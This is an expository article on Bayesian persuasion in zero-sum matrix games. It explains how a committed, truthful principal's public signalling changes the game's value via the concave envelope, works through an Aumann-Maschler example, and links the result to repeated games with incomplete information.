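# Bayesian persuasion in zero-sum games: how an informed principal changes the value of the game

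## The setting: a zero-sum game, an unknown state and an informed principal

Bayesian persuasion is the part of game theory about choosing what other people get to know. A principal who will learn a fact that matters to others commits in advance to a rule for disclosing it. The principal then learns the fact and makes the announcement the rule prescribes, and the others act on what they hear. The principal cannot change their options or payoffs. A survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), distinguishes the field from mechanism design on this basis: a mechanism designer sets the rules of the game, while in information design the rules stay fixed and the principal controls only the players' information. Here the listeners are two players with exactly opposed interests. The question is whether a principal who only tells the truth, and makes the same announcement to both players,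 can change who wins, and by how much.

It isn't obvious that an informed principal can change the value of the game with a public announcement, since both players learn the same thing. Extra information never harms a person deciding alone, who can always ignore it, but it can do harm when several people interact. In *On the Hardness of Signaling*, Dughmi (2018) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with first observing that more information sometimes makes market outcomes worse. In a zero-sum game, any announcement that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's by the same amount.

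In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an informed outsider who does not play the game, whom they call the "maven". They ask which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax value

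A zero-sum matrix game is a table of numbers. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the number where the two cross. If that number is negative, the money flows the other way. Take this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 |

If the row player always plays Top, the column player will respond with Right, and the row player will get 1. If the row player always plays Bottom, the column player will respond with Left, and the row player will get 0. A predictable row player can therefore guarantee at most 1. A predictable column player could lose 3 by playing Left or 2 by playing Right, and so can limit the loss only to 2. This leaves a gap of 1 between what the two players can guarantee.

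Randomising closes the gap. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each row, or to each column. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) specifies that the opponent may know these probabilities but not which row or column will come up. If the row player chooses Top with probability x, the expected payoff is 3x against Left and x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x against Right. A column player who knows x will pick the column with the smaller payoff. Since 3x rises with x and 2 − x falls, the smaller payoff is largest where 3x = 2 − x, which gives x = 1/2 and a payoff of 3/2.

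Similarly, if the column player chooses Left with probability y, the row player's expected payoff is 1 + 2y from Top and 2 − 2y from Bottom. The larger of these is smallest at y = 1/4, where both equal 3/2. The row player can therefore secure an expected payoff of 3/2, and the column player can hold it to at most 3/2.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers coincide in every finite zero-sum game. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. If A is the matrix and x and y are now the players' whole lists of probabilities, the expected payoff is x^T A y and the theorem reads

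max over x of min over y of x^T A y = min over y of max over x of x^T A y.

Against a known x, the column player never needs to randomise, because the payoff from a mixture of columns is an average of the payoffs from the separate columns and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Only the individual columns need checking, so the value can be found with a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints). The program finds probabilities x and the largest number u such that every column gives the row player at least u. The column player's problem is the dual of this program, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from the fact that the two programs have the same optimum.

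### A state that neither player knows

Suppose now that the payoff table depends on a state of nature that the players don't observe. There are M possible states, and each state θ has its own payoff matrix A^θ, with the same rows and columns throughout. The prior λ gives the probability of each state. Both players know all the matrices and the prior, but only the principal sees θ. The notation follows Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2016), *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*.

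Say that both players currently hold the belief μ, which assigns probability μ_θ to state θ. If they play x and y, the row player expects x^T A^θ y in state θ. Weighting the states by their probabilities gives

Σ μ_θ (x^T A^θ y) = x^T A^μ y, where A^μ = Σ μ_θ A^θ.

A^μ is the averaged matrix, in which each entry is its expected value across the states. The sum reduces to a single matrix because players who cannot tell the states apart must use the same x and y in every state. Players who care only about expected payoffs will therefore treat A^μ as an ordinary matrix game and solve it as above. The actual payoffs still come from the true matrix, which may look quite unlike A^μ. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2019) includes this payoff rule in its definition of the problem.

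A single averaged matrix describes the game only because the players share a belief about the state. If only the row player knew the state, that player could use a different x for each θ, and the column player would have to work out what the row player's choices revealed about the state. Public announcements keep the belief shared because both players start from the same prior and hear the same news.

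For each belief μ, define

val(μ) = max over x of min over columns j of (x^T A^μ)_j,

where (x^T A^μ)_j is the row player's expected payoff against column j. This is the value of the averaged game, and nearly everything that follows depends on its shape. The matrix A^μ changes in a straight line as the belief moves from one point to another, but val(μ) in general does not, because the players revise their strategies along the way.

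The principal's instrument is a signalling scheme. It specifies, for each state θ and each possible announcement σ, the probability φ(θ)_σ of announcing σ when the state is θ. Events then run in this order:

1. The principal chooses a scheme and commits to it, and both players see which scheme it is.
2. Nature draws the state θ from the prior λ.
3. The principal observes θ, draws an announcement σ with the probabilities that the scheme prescribes for θ, and makes it to both players.
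4. Both players update their belief from λ to the posterior μ^σ.
5. They play the game with matrix A^(μ^σ), and the column player pays the row player the entry of the true matrix A^θ.

In Tomala's *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (2021), the principal also publicly chooses the scheme before the state is drawn. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) makes the same assumption for players who compete for congested resources. The players need to know the scheme to interpret the announcement, and they need to trust the principal to follow it.

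The update in step 4 is Bayes' rule:

μ^σ_θ = λ_θ φ(θ)_σ / Σ_θ' λ_θ' φ(θ')_σ.

The denominator is the overall probability of hearing σ. (The formula printed by Bhaskar and colleagues omits the prior from the denominator. This is a slip, since the posterior probabilities would then not add up to one.) Suppose there are two states, with prior probability 1/3 on state 1. The principal always announces "A" in state 1, and tosses a fair coin to choose between "A" and "B" in state 2. The players hear "A" with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and half of that comes from state 1, so hearing "A" raises the probability they assign to state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. If they hear "B", they know that the state is 2.

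Nothing in this scheme is false. Telling the truth, in this model, means following the rule that one has published, and the rule may be as vague as the principal likes. At one extreme lies silence, a scheme with the same announcement in every state. Beliefs stay at the prior and the row player gets val(λ). At the other lies full disclosure, a separate announcement for each state. The players then always solve the true matrix, and the row player gets the average of the values of the matrices A^θ, weighted by the prior. For any scheme at all, the row player's expected payoff is

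Σ_σ Pr(σ) val(μ^σ),

the value at each posterior times the probability of reaching it.

The principal is usually assumed to work for the row player. This choice matters little, since a principal who favours the column player faces the same problem with the signs reversed. Dughmi notes that solving both problems also determines which payoffs a principal with any other aim could reach. By running the row player's best scheme with some probability and the column player's best scheme otherwise, the principal can reach every payoff between the two extremes, and no scheme can reach a payoff outside them.

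### Why zero-sum games make a clean test case

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so an announcement's effect on payoffs doesn't depend on which equilibrium the players reach. In most other games this effect is hard to determine, because the game that follows the announcement may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the verdict on the scheme may depend on which one we assume. Let v be the value of the zero-sum game. In any equilibrium the row player gets at least v, because they can always switch to a strategy that secures v. By the same reasoning, the column player loses at most v. Every equilibrium therefore gives the row player exactly v, so val(μ) is a single well-defined number.

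That number is also easy to compute with the linear program. Dughmi chose zero-sum games for both reasons. When a game's equilibria are hard to find, the disclosure problem might be hard only because of that. In a zero-sum game, if the best scheme is hard to find, the difficulty must come from choosing what to disclose.

Opposed interests also remove the most familiar benefit of information, which is helping people cooperate. In Dughmi's example of that benefit, a prisoners' dilemma, the reward for cooperating depends on a number θ, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and the two players cooperate when they expect θ to be at least 1. If the principal reveals nothing, they expect 0 and never cooperate. If the principal always reveals θ, they cooperate a third of the time. If the principal announces only whether θ exceeds −1, the players expect θ to be exactly 1 when they hear that it does, so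 they cooperate two thirds of the time. Both are better off than under full disclosure or none. A zero-sum game has no such joint gain, so if partial disclosure helps the row player, it must do so in some other way.

### The running example

One small game will serve throughout. It has two states, two rows and three columns:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
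| **State 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **State 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **State 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The game comes from the study of repeated games that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began in the 1960s. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, includes the same matrices among the subject's well-known elementary examples, citing Aumann and Maschler's 1995 book and a 1992 survey by Shmuel Zamir. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, trace the game to the third example in Zamir's survey and describe it as somewhat simpler than the one Aumann and Maschler had used for the same purpose. Their laboratory version multiplies every entry by 1.5 and adds 3 so that no payoff is negative. This rescales the value but doesn't change the optimal strategies.

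Let p be the probability that both players assign to state 1. The averaged matrix is then

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4p | 4 − 4p | 4p − 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4p | 4 − 4p | 2 − 4p |

The two rows differ only in the last column. Against Left the row player gets 4p whatever happens, and against Middle 4 − 4p. Against Right, Top earns 4p − 2 and Bottom earns the negative of that, so the row player should pick Top when p is above 1/2 and Bottom when it is below, for a payoff of |4p − 2|. This choice costs nothing against the other two columns. The column player then takes the cheapest of the three:

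val(p) = min{4p, 4 − 4p, |4p − 2|}.

| p | Left | Middle | Right | val(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The graph joins these points with straight lines, forming an M. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 again at p = 3/4, and falls to 0 at p = 1.

The shape depends on when the column player has a safe column. A column player who is sure of the state can hold the row player's payoff to zero by choosing Middle in state 1 or Left in state 2. A column player who thinks the states equally likely can hold the expected payoff to zero by choosing Right, because the row player doesn't know which row to choose against it. The row player gains only at beliefs between these, where the state is uncertain enough to make Left and Middle risky but one state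 is likely enough to make a guess against Right worthwhile.

Let the prior be p = 1/2. If the principal stays silent, the players solve the averaged matrix at 1/2, where both rows are (2, 2, 0), and the row player gets 0. If the principal discloses everything, the belief jumps to 1 or 0, the column player chooses the column that gives 0 in that state, and the row player again gets 0. Under either policy, the row player gains nothing from the principal's knowledge. The principal could also disclose partially, shifting the players' belief without revealing the state, and the question is whether any such scheme does better.

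## Choosing posterior beliefs: the concave envelope of the game's value

In the running example with an even prior, the principal can raise the row player's payoff from 0 to 1 with an announcement that names the true state three times out of four. Trial and error could find this scheme in so small a game, but it couldn't show that no other scheme does better, since the principal may use any number of announcements with any probabilities. Aumann and Maschler's method, from their work on repeated games, avoids this problem. The principal first chooses the posteriors that the players should end up with and how often each should occur, then works back to the announcements.

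### The splitting lemma

Take any public scheme, and let α_σ = Σ_θ λ_θ φ(θ)_σ be the overall probability of the announcement σ. Bayes' rule then gives

α_σ μ^σ_θ = λ_θ φ(θ)_σ,

since both sides are the probability that the state is θ and the announcement is σ. Now add this up over all announcements. In each state the announcement probabilities φ(θ)_σ sum to one, so

Σ_σ α_σ μ^σ_θ = λ_θ for every state θ.

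The posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior, so every scheme produces a split of the prior. If one announcement makes the players more confident of state 1, another must make them less confident of it. With a prior of 0.4 on state 1, therefore, no scheme can bring the players to a belief of 3/4 or more with probability above 0.4/0.75, or about 53%, because those beliefs alone would push the average above 0.4.

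The converse is the more useful half of the lemma: every split of the prior comes from some scheme. Suppose the principal wants the posteriors μ^σ to occur with probabilities α_σ, and these average to λ. The scheme that does it is

φ(θ)_σ = α_σ μ^σ_θ / λ_θ.

For a fixed state θ, the numerators sum over σ to λ_θ, so the probabilities sum to one. The overall probability of σ is Σ_θ λ_θ φ(θ)_σ = α_σ Σ_θ μ^σ_θ = α_σ. Bayes' rule then gives λ_θ φ(θ)_σ / α_σ = μ^σ_θ, the intended posterior. The formula is undefined for a state with prior probability zero, but such a state never occurs, so the principal can assign it any announcement probabilities.

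Tomala credits the lemma to Aumann and Maschler and dates it to 1965. Dughmi leaves the converse to the reader as "elementary yet thought provoking". Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove it with the same formula for a principal who informs a single decision maker. They call the averaging condition Bayes plausibility, and *Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) calls it the Bayesian consistency condition. This condition is the only restriction that rational updating puts on the principal.

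### Why the best value is the concave envelope

A scheme with weights α_σ and posteriors μ^σ gives the row player Σ_σ α_σ val(μ^σ). Let opt(λ) be the most that any public scheme can give the row player when the prior is λ. By the splitting lemma,

opt(λ) = max Σ_σ α_σ val(μ^σ) over all splits of λ.

With two states, this maximum can be read off a graph of val against the probability p of state 1. Any two points of the graph on either side of the prior can be joined by a straight line. The line's height at the prior is the payoff from the scheme that splits the prior into the beliefs at those two points, so the principal chooses the line that is highest there. The maximum heights for all priors form the concave envelope, cav val, which has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph.

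The proof works for any number of states, and most of it consists in showing that opt is itself concave. Let the prior λ be an average of two other priors, λ = tλ¹ + (1 − t)λ², with t between 0 and 1. Take the best split of λ¹ and multiply its weights by t, then take the best split of λ² and multiply its weights by 1 − t. All these posteriors together average to tλ¹ + (1 − t)λ², so they form a split of λ. It may not be the best one, but it already earns t opt(λ¹) + (1 − t) opt(λ²). Hence

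opt(λ) ≥ t opt(λ¹) + (1 − t) opt(λ²),

which is what concavity means. Bhaskar and colleagues give this argument in a single sentence.

Silence is always available, so opt is also nowhere below val. It remains to show that no lower function has both properties. Let g be any concave function that is nowhere below val. For every split of λ,

Σ_σ α_σ val(μ^σ) ≤ Σ_σ α_σ g(μ^σ) ≤ g(λ).

The first inequality holds because g is at least val everywhere, and the second because g is concave. So no scheme earns more than g(λ), and opt lies nowhere above g. This makes opt the lowest concave function that is nowhere below val:

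opt(λ) = cav val(λ).

In a zero-sum game, the principal always has a best scheme, however players break ties, because val is continuous in the belief. Renault notes that when the belief changes, val changes by at most the largest payoff in absolute value times the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. This bound also implies that announcements that barely change beliefs can barely change the payoff. In models with one decision maker, the principal's payoff can jump at a belief where the decision maker is indifferent between two actions, so the principal may be able to approach the best value but not reach it. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that ties are broken in the principal's favor. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, assume the opposite, so that their results hold however the listener breaks ties.

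### Announcements made before the principal's own

Because opt is concave, a principal working for the row player can't gain from having someone else publish information about the state first. Suppose a newspaper report moves both players' belief from λ to λ¹ with probability t, and to λ² otherwise. The principal then uses the best scheme for the resulting belief, and the row player expects t opt(λ¹) + (1 − t) opt(λ²). This is never more than opt(λ), because the principal could have included the newspaper's report in the scheme.

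The report can do harm, though. If it reveals the state in the running example, the row player gets 0 and the principal has nothing left to disclose. If it only moves the players' belief from 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4, it does no harm, because the principal would have chosen those same posteriors.

None of this applies to val itself, which need not be concave. In the running example, val(1/2) = 0, while the average of val(1/4) and val(3/4) is 1. So if the principal stays silent, someone else's public report may well raise the row player's payoff. If val were concave, no scheme could give the row player more than silence does. In general, a principal can raise the row player's payoff by at most cav val(λ) − val(λ).

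### The running example solved

A string stretched over the M-shaped graph of val runs straight from one peak to the other:

- cav val(p) = 4p for p up to 1/4;
- cav val(p) = 1 for p between 1/4 and 3/4;
- cav val(p) = 4 − 4p for p from 3/4 upwards.

At the even prior, the principal should therefore split the belief 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4, each with probability 1/2. The announcement "low" produces a belief of 1/4 that the state is 1, and "high" produces a belief of 3/4. In state 1, the formula gives "high" a probability of (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 and "low" a probability of 1/4. In state 2, these probabilities are reversed.

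After "high", the row player chooses Top, and the column player's best replies are Middle and Right. Middle gives the row player 0 in state 1, which now has probability 3/4, and 4 in state 2, for an expected payoff of 1. Right gives the row player 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, for the same expected payoff. After "low", the situation is the mirror image, with Bottom in place of Top and Left in place of Middle, so the row player's expected payoff is again 1.

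The column player learns something true from the announcement and is free to ignore it, but still ends up worse off because the row player hears it too. If the column player ignores the announcement and keeps to Right, which is safe when nothing is announced, the row player now picks the better row three times out of four, and the column player loses 1 on average.

The announcement also must not be too accurate. Suppose it names the true state with probability q in both states, where q is at least 1/2. The posteriors are q and 1 − q, and the row player gets the smaller of 4q − 2 and 4 − 4q. This payoff rises from 0 at q = 1/2, where the announcement is uninformative, to 1 at q = 3/4, then falls back to 0 at q = 1. Up to 3/4, greater accuracy mainly helps the row player choose a row against Right. Beyond 3/4, it helps the column player choose between Left and Middle.

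A more complicated scheme can't do better than 1, because val is at most 1 at every belief and therefore any average of its values is also at most 1.

Now let the prior be p = 0.4. Silence gives the row player val(0.4) = 0.4. The same two posteriors remain best, but they must now average to 0.4, which requires a weight of 0.7 on 1/4 and 0.3 on 3/4. The announcement probabilities become less symmetrical:

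| Prior on state 1 | True state | Probability of "low" | Probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The row player again gets 1, up from 0.4. For every prior between 1/4 and 3/4, the principal induces the same two posterior beliefs, and the prior changes only how often each one occurs.

At p = 0.1 the principal cannot raise the row player's payoff, because silence gives 0.4 and cav val(0.1) is also 0.4. We can check this without drawing the envelope, since val(p) is never above 4p and the average of 4p over any split of 0.1 is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Aiming for the peak at 3/4 would lower the payoff. Even with 0 as the other posterior, the players would reach 3/4 with a probability of only 0.1/0.75, or about 13%, and the row player would get 0.13 instead of 0.4. Splitting 0.1 into 0 and 1/4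 also gives 0.4, because val is a straight line between those beliefs, so silence isn't the only best scheme.

(A straight line that touches the envelope at the prior and lies nowhere below val, such as 4p here, certifies that a scheme is optimal in any such problem, and Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, interpret it as a set of prices on the states.)

A public announcement can also change which player wins on average. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of the running example lowers val by 1/2 everywhere and leaves the players' best strategies unchanged. At the even prior, the row player now loses an average of 1/2 if the principal either says nothing or reveals the state, but wins an average of 1/2 with the three-in-four announcement.

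### When silence is best, and when full disclosure is

Whether disclosure helps the row player depends on which player can make better use of it. Suppose first that the row player has only one row, so only the column player has a choice. Then val(μ) is the minimum of several linear functions of μ, one for each column, and is therefore concave. Silence is best for the row player, since any news could only help the opponent. If instead the column player has only one column, val(μ) is the maximum of several linear functions and is therefore convex. The line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph, so the principal should spread the posteriors as far apart as possible by revealing the state.

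One of Tomala's examples belongs to this second kind, although it has two columns. The row player gets 1 for Top in state 1 and for Bottom in state 2, and 0 otherwise, whichever column the opponent picks, so val(p) = max{p, 1 − p}. With an even prior, the row player gets 1/2 with no disclosure and 1 with full disclosure.

When both players have real choices, information helps each of them against the other, and the shape of val depends on the balance. In some games the balance falls the same way at every belief. Renault's well-known examples include a game with diagonal matrices in which the row player gets 1 at Top and Left in state 1, gets 1 at Bottom and Right in state 2, and gets 0 everywhere else. If the row player chooses Top with probability x, the expected payoff is px against Left and (1 − p)(1 − x) against Right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 1 − p,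 so

val(p) = p(1 − p).

This function is concave, so the principal does best by revealing nothing. With an even prior, the row player then gets 1/4. If the principal reveals the state, the column player avoids the only column where they could lose anything, and the row player gets 0.

If we change the sign of every entry, the row player loses 1 where they used to win it, and the same calculation gives val(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex. Full disclosure is now best, because a row player who knows the state can always choose the harmless row and lose nothing. Under silence with an even prior, they lose 1/4. This is the original game with the players' roles exchanged, and in both versions disclosure helps the player who has to avoid the nonzero cell.

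Kamenica and Gentzkow state that, in their one-listener model, the principal should disclose nothing if her payoff is concave in the listener's belief and everything if it is convex. In many games, the payoff is neither. In the running example, val is concave around each peak and has a convex kink at 1/2, so the best scheme moves the players' beliefs away from the kink but no further than the peaks.

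### How many announcements the principal needs

The splits above used at most two posteriors. With more states, the principal may need more, and the number matters for later questions of computation. Dughmi and Bhaskar et al. both allow M + 1 announcements for M states, relying on a theorem that Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911. By this theorem, any weighted average of points from a set in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. A belief over M states has M − 1 free coordinates, since the last probability follows from the others, and the payoff adds one more. Each posterior together with its value is therefore a point in M-dimensional space. The prior together with the scheme's payoff is a weighted average of such points, so M + 1 posteriors are enough.

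In fact M are enough. Suppose that a scheme uses M + 1 or more different posteriors. Each posterior is a list of M numbers, and more than M such lists are always linearly dependent. There are therefore numbers c_σ, not all zero, for which

Σ_σ c_σ μ^σ = 0.

The probabilities within each posterior sum to one, so the c_σ sum to zero, and some are positive and some negative. Suppose the principal changes every weight from α_σ to α_σ + s c_σ for a small number s. The new weights still sum to one, and the posteriors still average to the prior. The row player's payoff changes by s Σ_σ c_σ val(μ^σ), and the principal can choose the sign of s so that the payoff doesn't fall. The principal then moves s further from zero until one of the weights reaches zero, and drops that posterior. Repeating this leaves at most M posteriors without lowering the row player's payoff.

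Le Treust and Tomala give the number of states as the usual bound, and Zhong (2018) gets the same number in *Information design possibility set*. The bound M + 1 is correct but slightly looser than necessary. It comes from applying Carathéodory's theorem to an arbitrary average, but an optimal scheme lies on the upper surface of the set of possible averages, which has one dimension fewer.

The extra announcement may be necessary when the principal faces a further constraint. Le Treust and Tomala study a principal who must communicate through a limited or noisy channel, and find that the optimum may require M + 1 posteriors. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Constrained Information Design*, extend this to K constraints, with a bound of M + K posteriors. In the argument above, each constraint adds a quantity that must stay fixed while the weights shift, so the scheme needs one more posterior to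 guarantee that a harmless shift exists.

A principal with fewer than M announcements may get a lower value. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, show that with only k announcements, the best value is given by a version of the concave envelope in which each average uses at most k points. In the running example, a single announcement conveys no information, so at the even prior the principal loses the whole gain of 1.

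The best scheme therefore always has a short description, consisting of at most M announcement probabilities for each of the M states. Any difficulty in finding the scheme is not due to the length of this description.

### The range of payoffs a principal can reach

A principal who favours the column player picks the split of the prior with the smallest average of val, which is the same as the split with the largest average of −val. By the result above, the largest average of −val is cav(−val), so the row player gets

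−cav(−val)(λ) = vex val(λ),

the convex envelope of val at the prior. One can picture a string pulled tight against the graph from below.

In the running example, val is never negative and is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so vex val is 0 at every prior, and full disclosure always achieves it. At p = 0.1, a principal working for the row player stays silent and secures 0.4 for them, while a principal working for the column player reveals the state and reduces the value to 0. At p = 0.5, the column player's principal can either reveal the state or stay silent, since silence also gives 0.

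The attainable payoffs run from vex val(λ) to cav val(λ). To give the row player a payoff v between these two ends, the principal can use Dughmi's mixture of the two extreme schemes, running the row player's best scheme with probability

(v − vex val(λ)) / (cav val(λ) − vex val(λ))

and the column player's best scheme otherwise. The draw that selects the scheme must not depend on the state, and the principal has to tell the players which scheme was selected. Otherwise an announcement that both schemes use would leave the players with a blend of two posteriors, and the value at a blend is in general not the blend of the values.

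Such a lottery is often unnecessary. To give the row player 1/2 in the running example with an even prior, the principal could toss a coin to choose between the three-in-four announcement and full disclosure. An announcement that is right with probability 5/8 would give the same value, as would one that is right with probability 7/8. Zhong proves a more general result for a principal who cares about several quantities at once. With finitely many states, the combinations of expected values that disclosure can produce form a closed, bounded and convex set, so it has no gaps.

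With an even prior, the row player's payoffs in the four games above are as follows:

| Game | Lowest attainable | Silence | Full disclosure | Highest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal matrices | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Diagonal matrices, signs changed | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Column makes no difference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last three games, silence and full disclosure give the two extreme payoffs, and partial disclosure gives only payoffs between them. In the running example, silence and full disclosure both give the lowest payoff, 0, and any higher payoff requires partial disclosure.

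## Repeated games since the 1960s: an informed player who reveals by playing

Aumann and Maschler found the concave envelope while studying a problem with no principal. In it, the row player knows the state, the column player doesn't, and they play the same matrix game many times. The column player watches the row player's moves for clues about the state, so the row player may reveal the state by using this knowledge.

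The problem came from Cold War diplomacy. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns studied gradual disarmament under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in a setting where neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it. Their technical reports, dated 1966 to 1968, were hard to obtain. A reviewer in *Reviews and Comments* recalls finding the reports' code numbers in 1978 and getting copies only after happening to meet someone who had them. MIT Press published the work as a book in 1995.

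### Using knowledge gives it away

Nature draws the state once, from the prior λ, and only the row player learns it. The players then play n rounds with the true matrix A^θ. After each round, both see which row and column were played, but the column player doesn't see the payoffs, which could reveal the state. The row player's payoff is the average over the n rounds. Let V_n(λ) be the value of this game.

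The diagonal game pays the row player 1 at Top and Left in state 1, 1 at Bottom and Right in state 2, and otherwise nothing. The prior gives the two states equal probability. In a single round, the row player should choose Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, since the other row pays nothing in that state. The column player can only guess the state, so the row player's expected payoff is 1/2, which is V_row(λ) for this game. If the game is repeated, the column player learns the state from the first move and then picks the column that pays nothing. A row player who always chooses the row that suits the state therefore expects an average of only 1/(2n) over n rounds.

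A row player who ignores their knowledge of the state gets val(1/2) = 1/4 in every round. Ignoring it until the last round, when revealing it can no longer reduce later payoffs, is better. This gives an average of (n + 1)/(4n), or 3/8 for two rounds and 1/3 for three. Jacquemet and Koessler calculate that this plan is optimal for up to three rounds. With four, the row player should reveal a little information from the first round, choosing Top then with probability 4/7 in state 1 and 3/7 in state 2. This raises the average slightly, from about 0.313 to 0.321.

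Such plans come from a recursive formula. Let x^θ be the row player's mixed strategy for the first round in state θ, and let μ^i be the column player's posterior after seeing row i. Then

(n + 1) V_(n+1)(λ) = max over x^θ of min over y of [ Σ_θ λ_θ (x^θ)^T A^θ y + n Σ_i Pr(i) V_n(μ^i) ].

The first sum is the payoff in this round, which the row player can raise by playing differently in different states. The second is the value of the remaining rounds at the belief that results from the row player's move. V_n is concave, so moving the belief can only lower this sum.

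### The long-run value

Aumann and Maschler proved that for every number of rounds n,

cav val(λ) ≤ V_n(λ) ≤ cav val(λ) + C/√n,

where C doesn't depend on n. As the game gets longer, the value per round falls towards cav val(λ).

This long-run value, which an informed row player can secure per round, is also the highest payoff a principal can achieve with a public scheme before a single round. By symmetry, if the column player is informed, the long-run value is vex val(λ). A principal can therefore reach payoffs ranging from the long-run value with an informed column player to the long-run value with an informed row player.

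The lower bound follows from the splitting lemma. The row player takes the best split of the prior, with posteriors μ^σ and weights α_σ. Before the first round, they privately draw σ with the probabilities the lemma gives for the true state. They then play an optimal strategy for the averaged matrix A^(μ^σ) in every round, as if they knew only μ^σ.

If the column player could see σ, their belief would be μ^σ and would stay there, because the row player's later moves depend on σ alone. The row player would then get at least val(μ^σ) in each round, which averages over σ to at least Σ_σ α_σ val(μ^σ) = cav val(λ). A column player who can't see σ has fewer strategies, so can't do better. The guarantee therefore holds in every round and for every n.

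In the running example with an even prior, the row player following this strategy plays the same row in every round. That row is Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4 in state 1, and these probabilities are reversed in state 2. The first move takes the place of the principal's announcement. A column player who sees Top assigns probability 3/4 to state 1, learns nothing from later moves, and loses at least 1 per round on average.

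### Why the row player can't get more

For the upper bound, suppose the column player knows the row player's strategy. If the column player can keep the row player's payoff at or below the same number against every strategy, then by the minimax theorem the value of a game with finitely many rounds is at most that number.

Let μ_t be the column player's belief before round t. The row player uses x^θ in state θ, so the column player expects row i with the average probability x̄_i = Σ_θ μ_tθ x^θ_i. The column player chooses a best reply to x̄ in the averaged matrix A^(μ_t). If the row player used the same mixture in every state, this reply would hold the payoff to val(μ_t) or less. Any excess comes from the differences between the mixtures, and it is at most

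K Σ_i Σ_θ μ_tθ |x^θ_i − x̄_i|,

where K is the largest payoff in absolute value. Bayes' rule gives μ_tθ x^θ_i = x̄_i μ^i_θ, so the double sum equals

Σ_i x̄_i Σ_θ |μ^i_θ − μ_tθ|.

This is the expected movement of the column player's belief during the round. The row player can therefore profit from their knowledge only by moving that belief.

The belief can move only so much in total. Its expected next value always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. For a martingale, the expected squares of the separate changes add up to the expected square of the overall change. The probability of state θ starts at λ_θ and stays between 0 and 1, so this total is at most λ_θ(1 − λ_θ), however many rounds there are. For a given total of squares, the sum of the absolute changes is largest when all of them are equal, and is then √(n λ_θ(1 − λ_θ)). Dividing by n, the average excess per round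 is at most

K Σ_θ √(λ_θ(1 − λ_θ)) / √n.

The rest of the payoff is an average of val(μ_t). The possible beliefs before any given round form a split of the prior, so the expected value of val(μ_t) is at most cav val(λ). This completes the proof, which Tomala gives more briefly.

With two states and an even prior, the bound on the excess is K/√n. For the running example, that is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. The true excess can be far smaller. Undoing the rescaling in Jacquemet and Koessler's figures gives a value of 2 for one round of the running example and exactly 1 for any larger number of rounds. In the two-round game, suppose the row player picks the row that suits the state with probability x of at least 3/4 in the first round and with certainty in the second. The column player's equilibrium reply is Right in the first round, then Middle after Top or Left after Bottom.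 The row player's expected payoff is 4x − 2 in the first round and 4(1 − x) in the second, which totals 2 for any such x, or 1 per round.

If the game never ends, the column player needs a single strategy that works against every strategy of the row player. Tomala's construction starts from a straight line that touches the envelope at the prior and lies nowhere below val. Let ξ_θ be the line's height where state θ is certain. For each state, the column player keeps a running average of what the row player would have earned if that were the true state. When any average exceeds its target ξ_θ, the column player scales the excesses to sum to one, treats them as a belief q, and plays an optimal strategy for A^q. Since val(q) is no higher than the line at q, this pushes the averages back towards their targets. In the long run, the row player gets at most ξ_θ in every state θ.

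This also explains why the row player, unlike a principal, does not need the ability to commit. Its lottery secures cav val(λ) whatever the column player believes about the lottery. The row player also does not gain in the long run by cheating on the lottery, for example by always choosing Top in state 1 of the running example, because the column player can hold the average payoff to 1 in each state separately.

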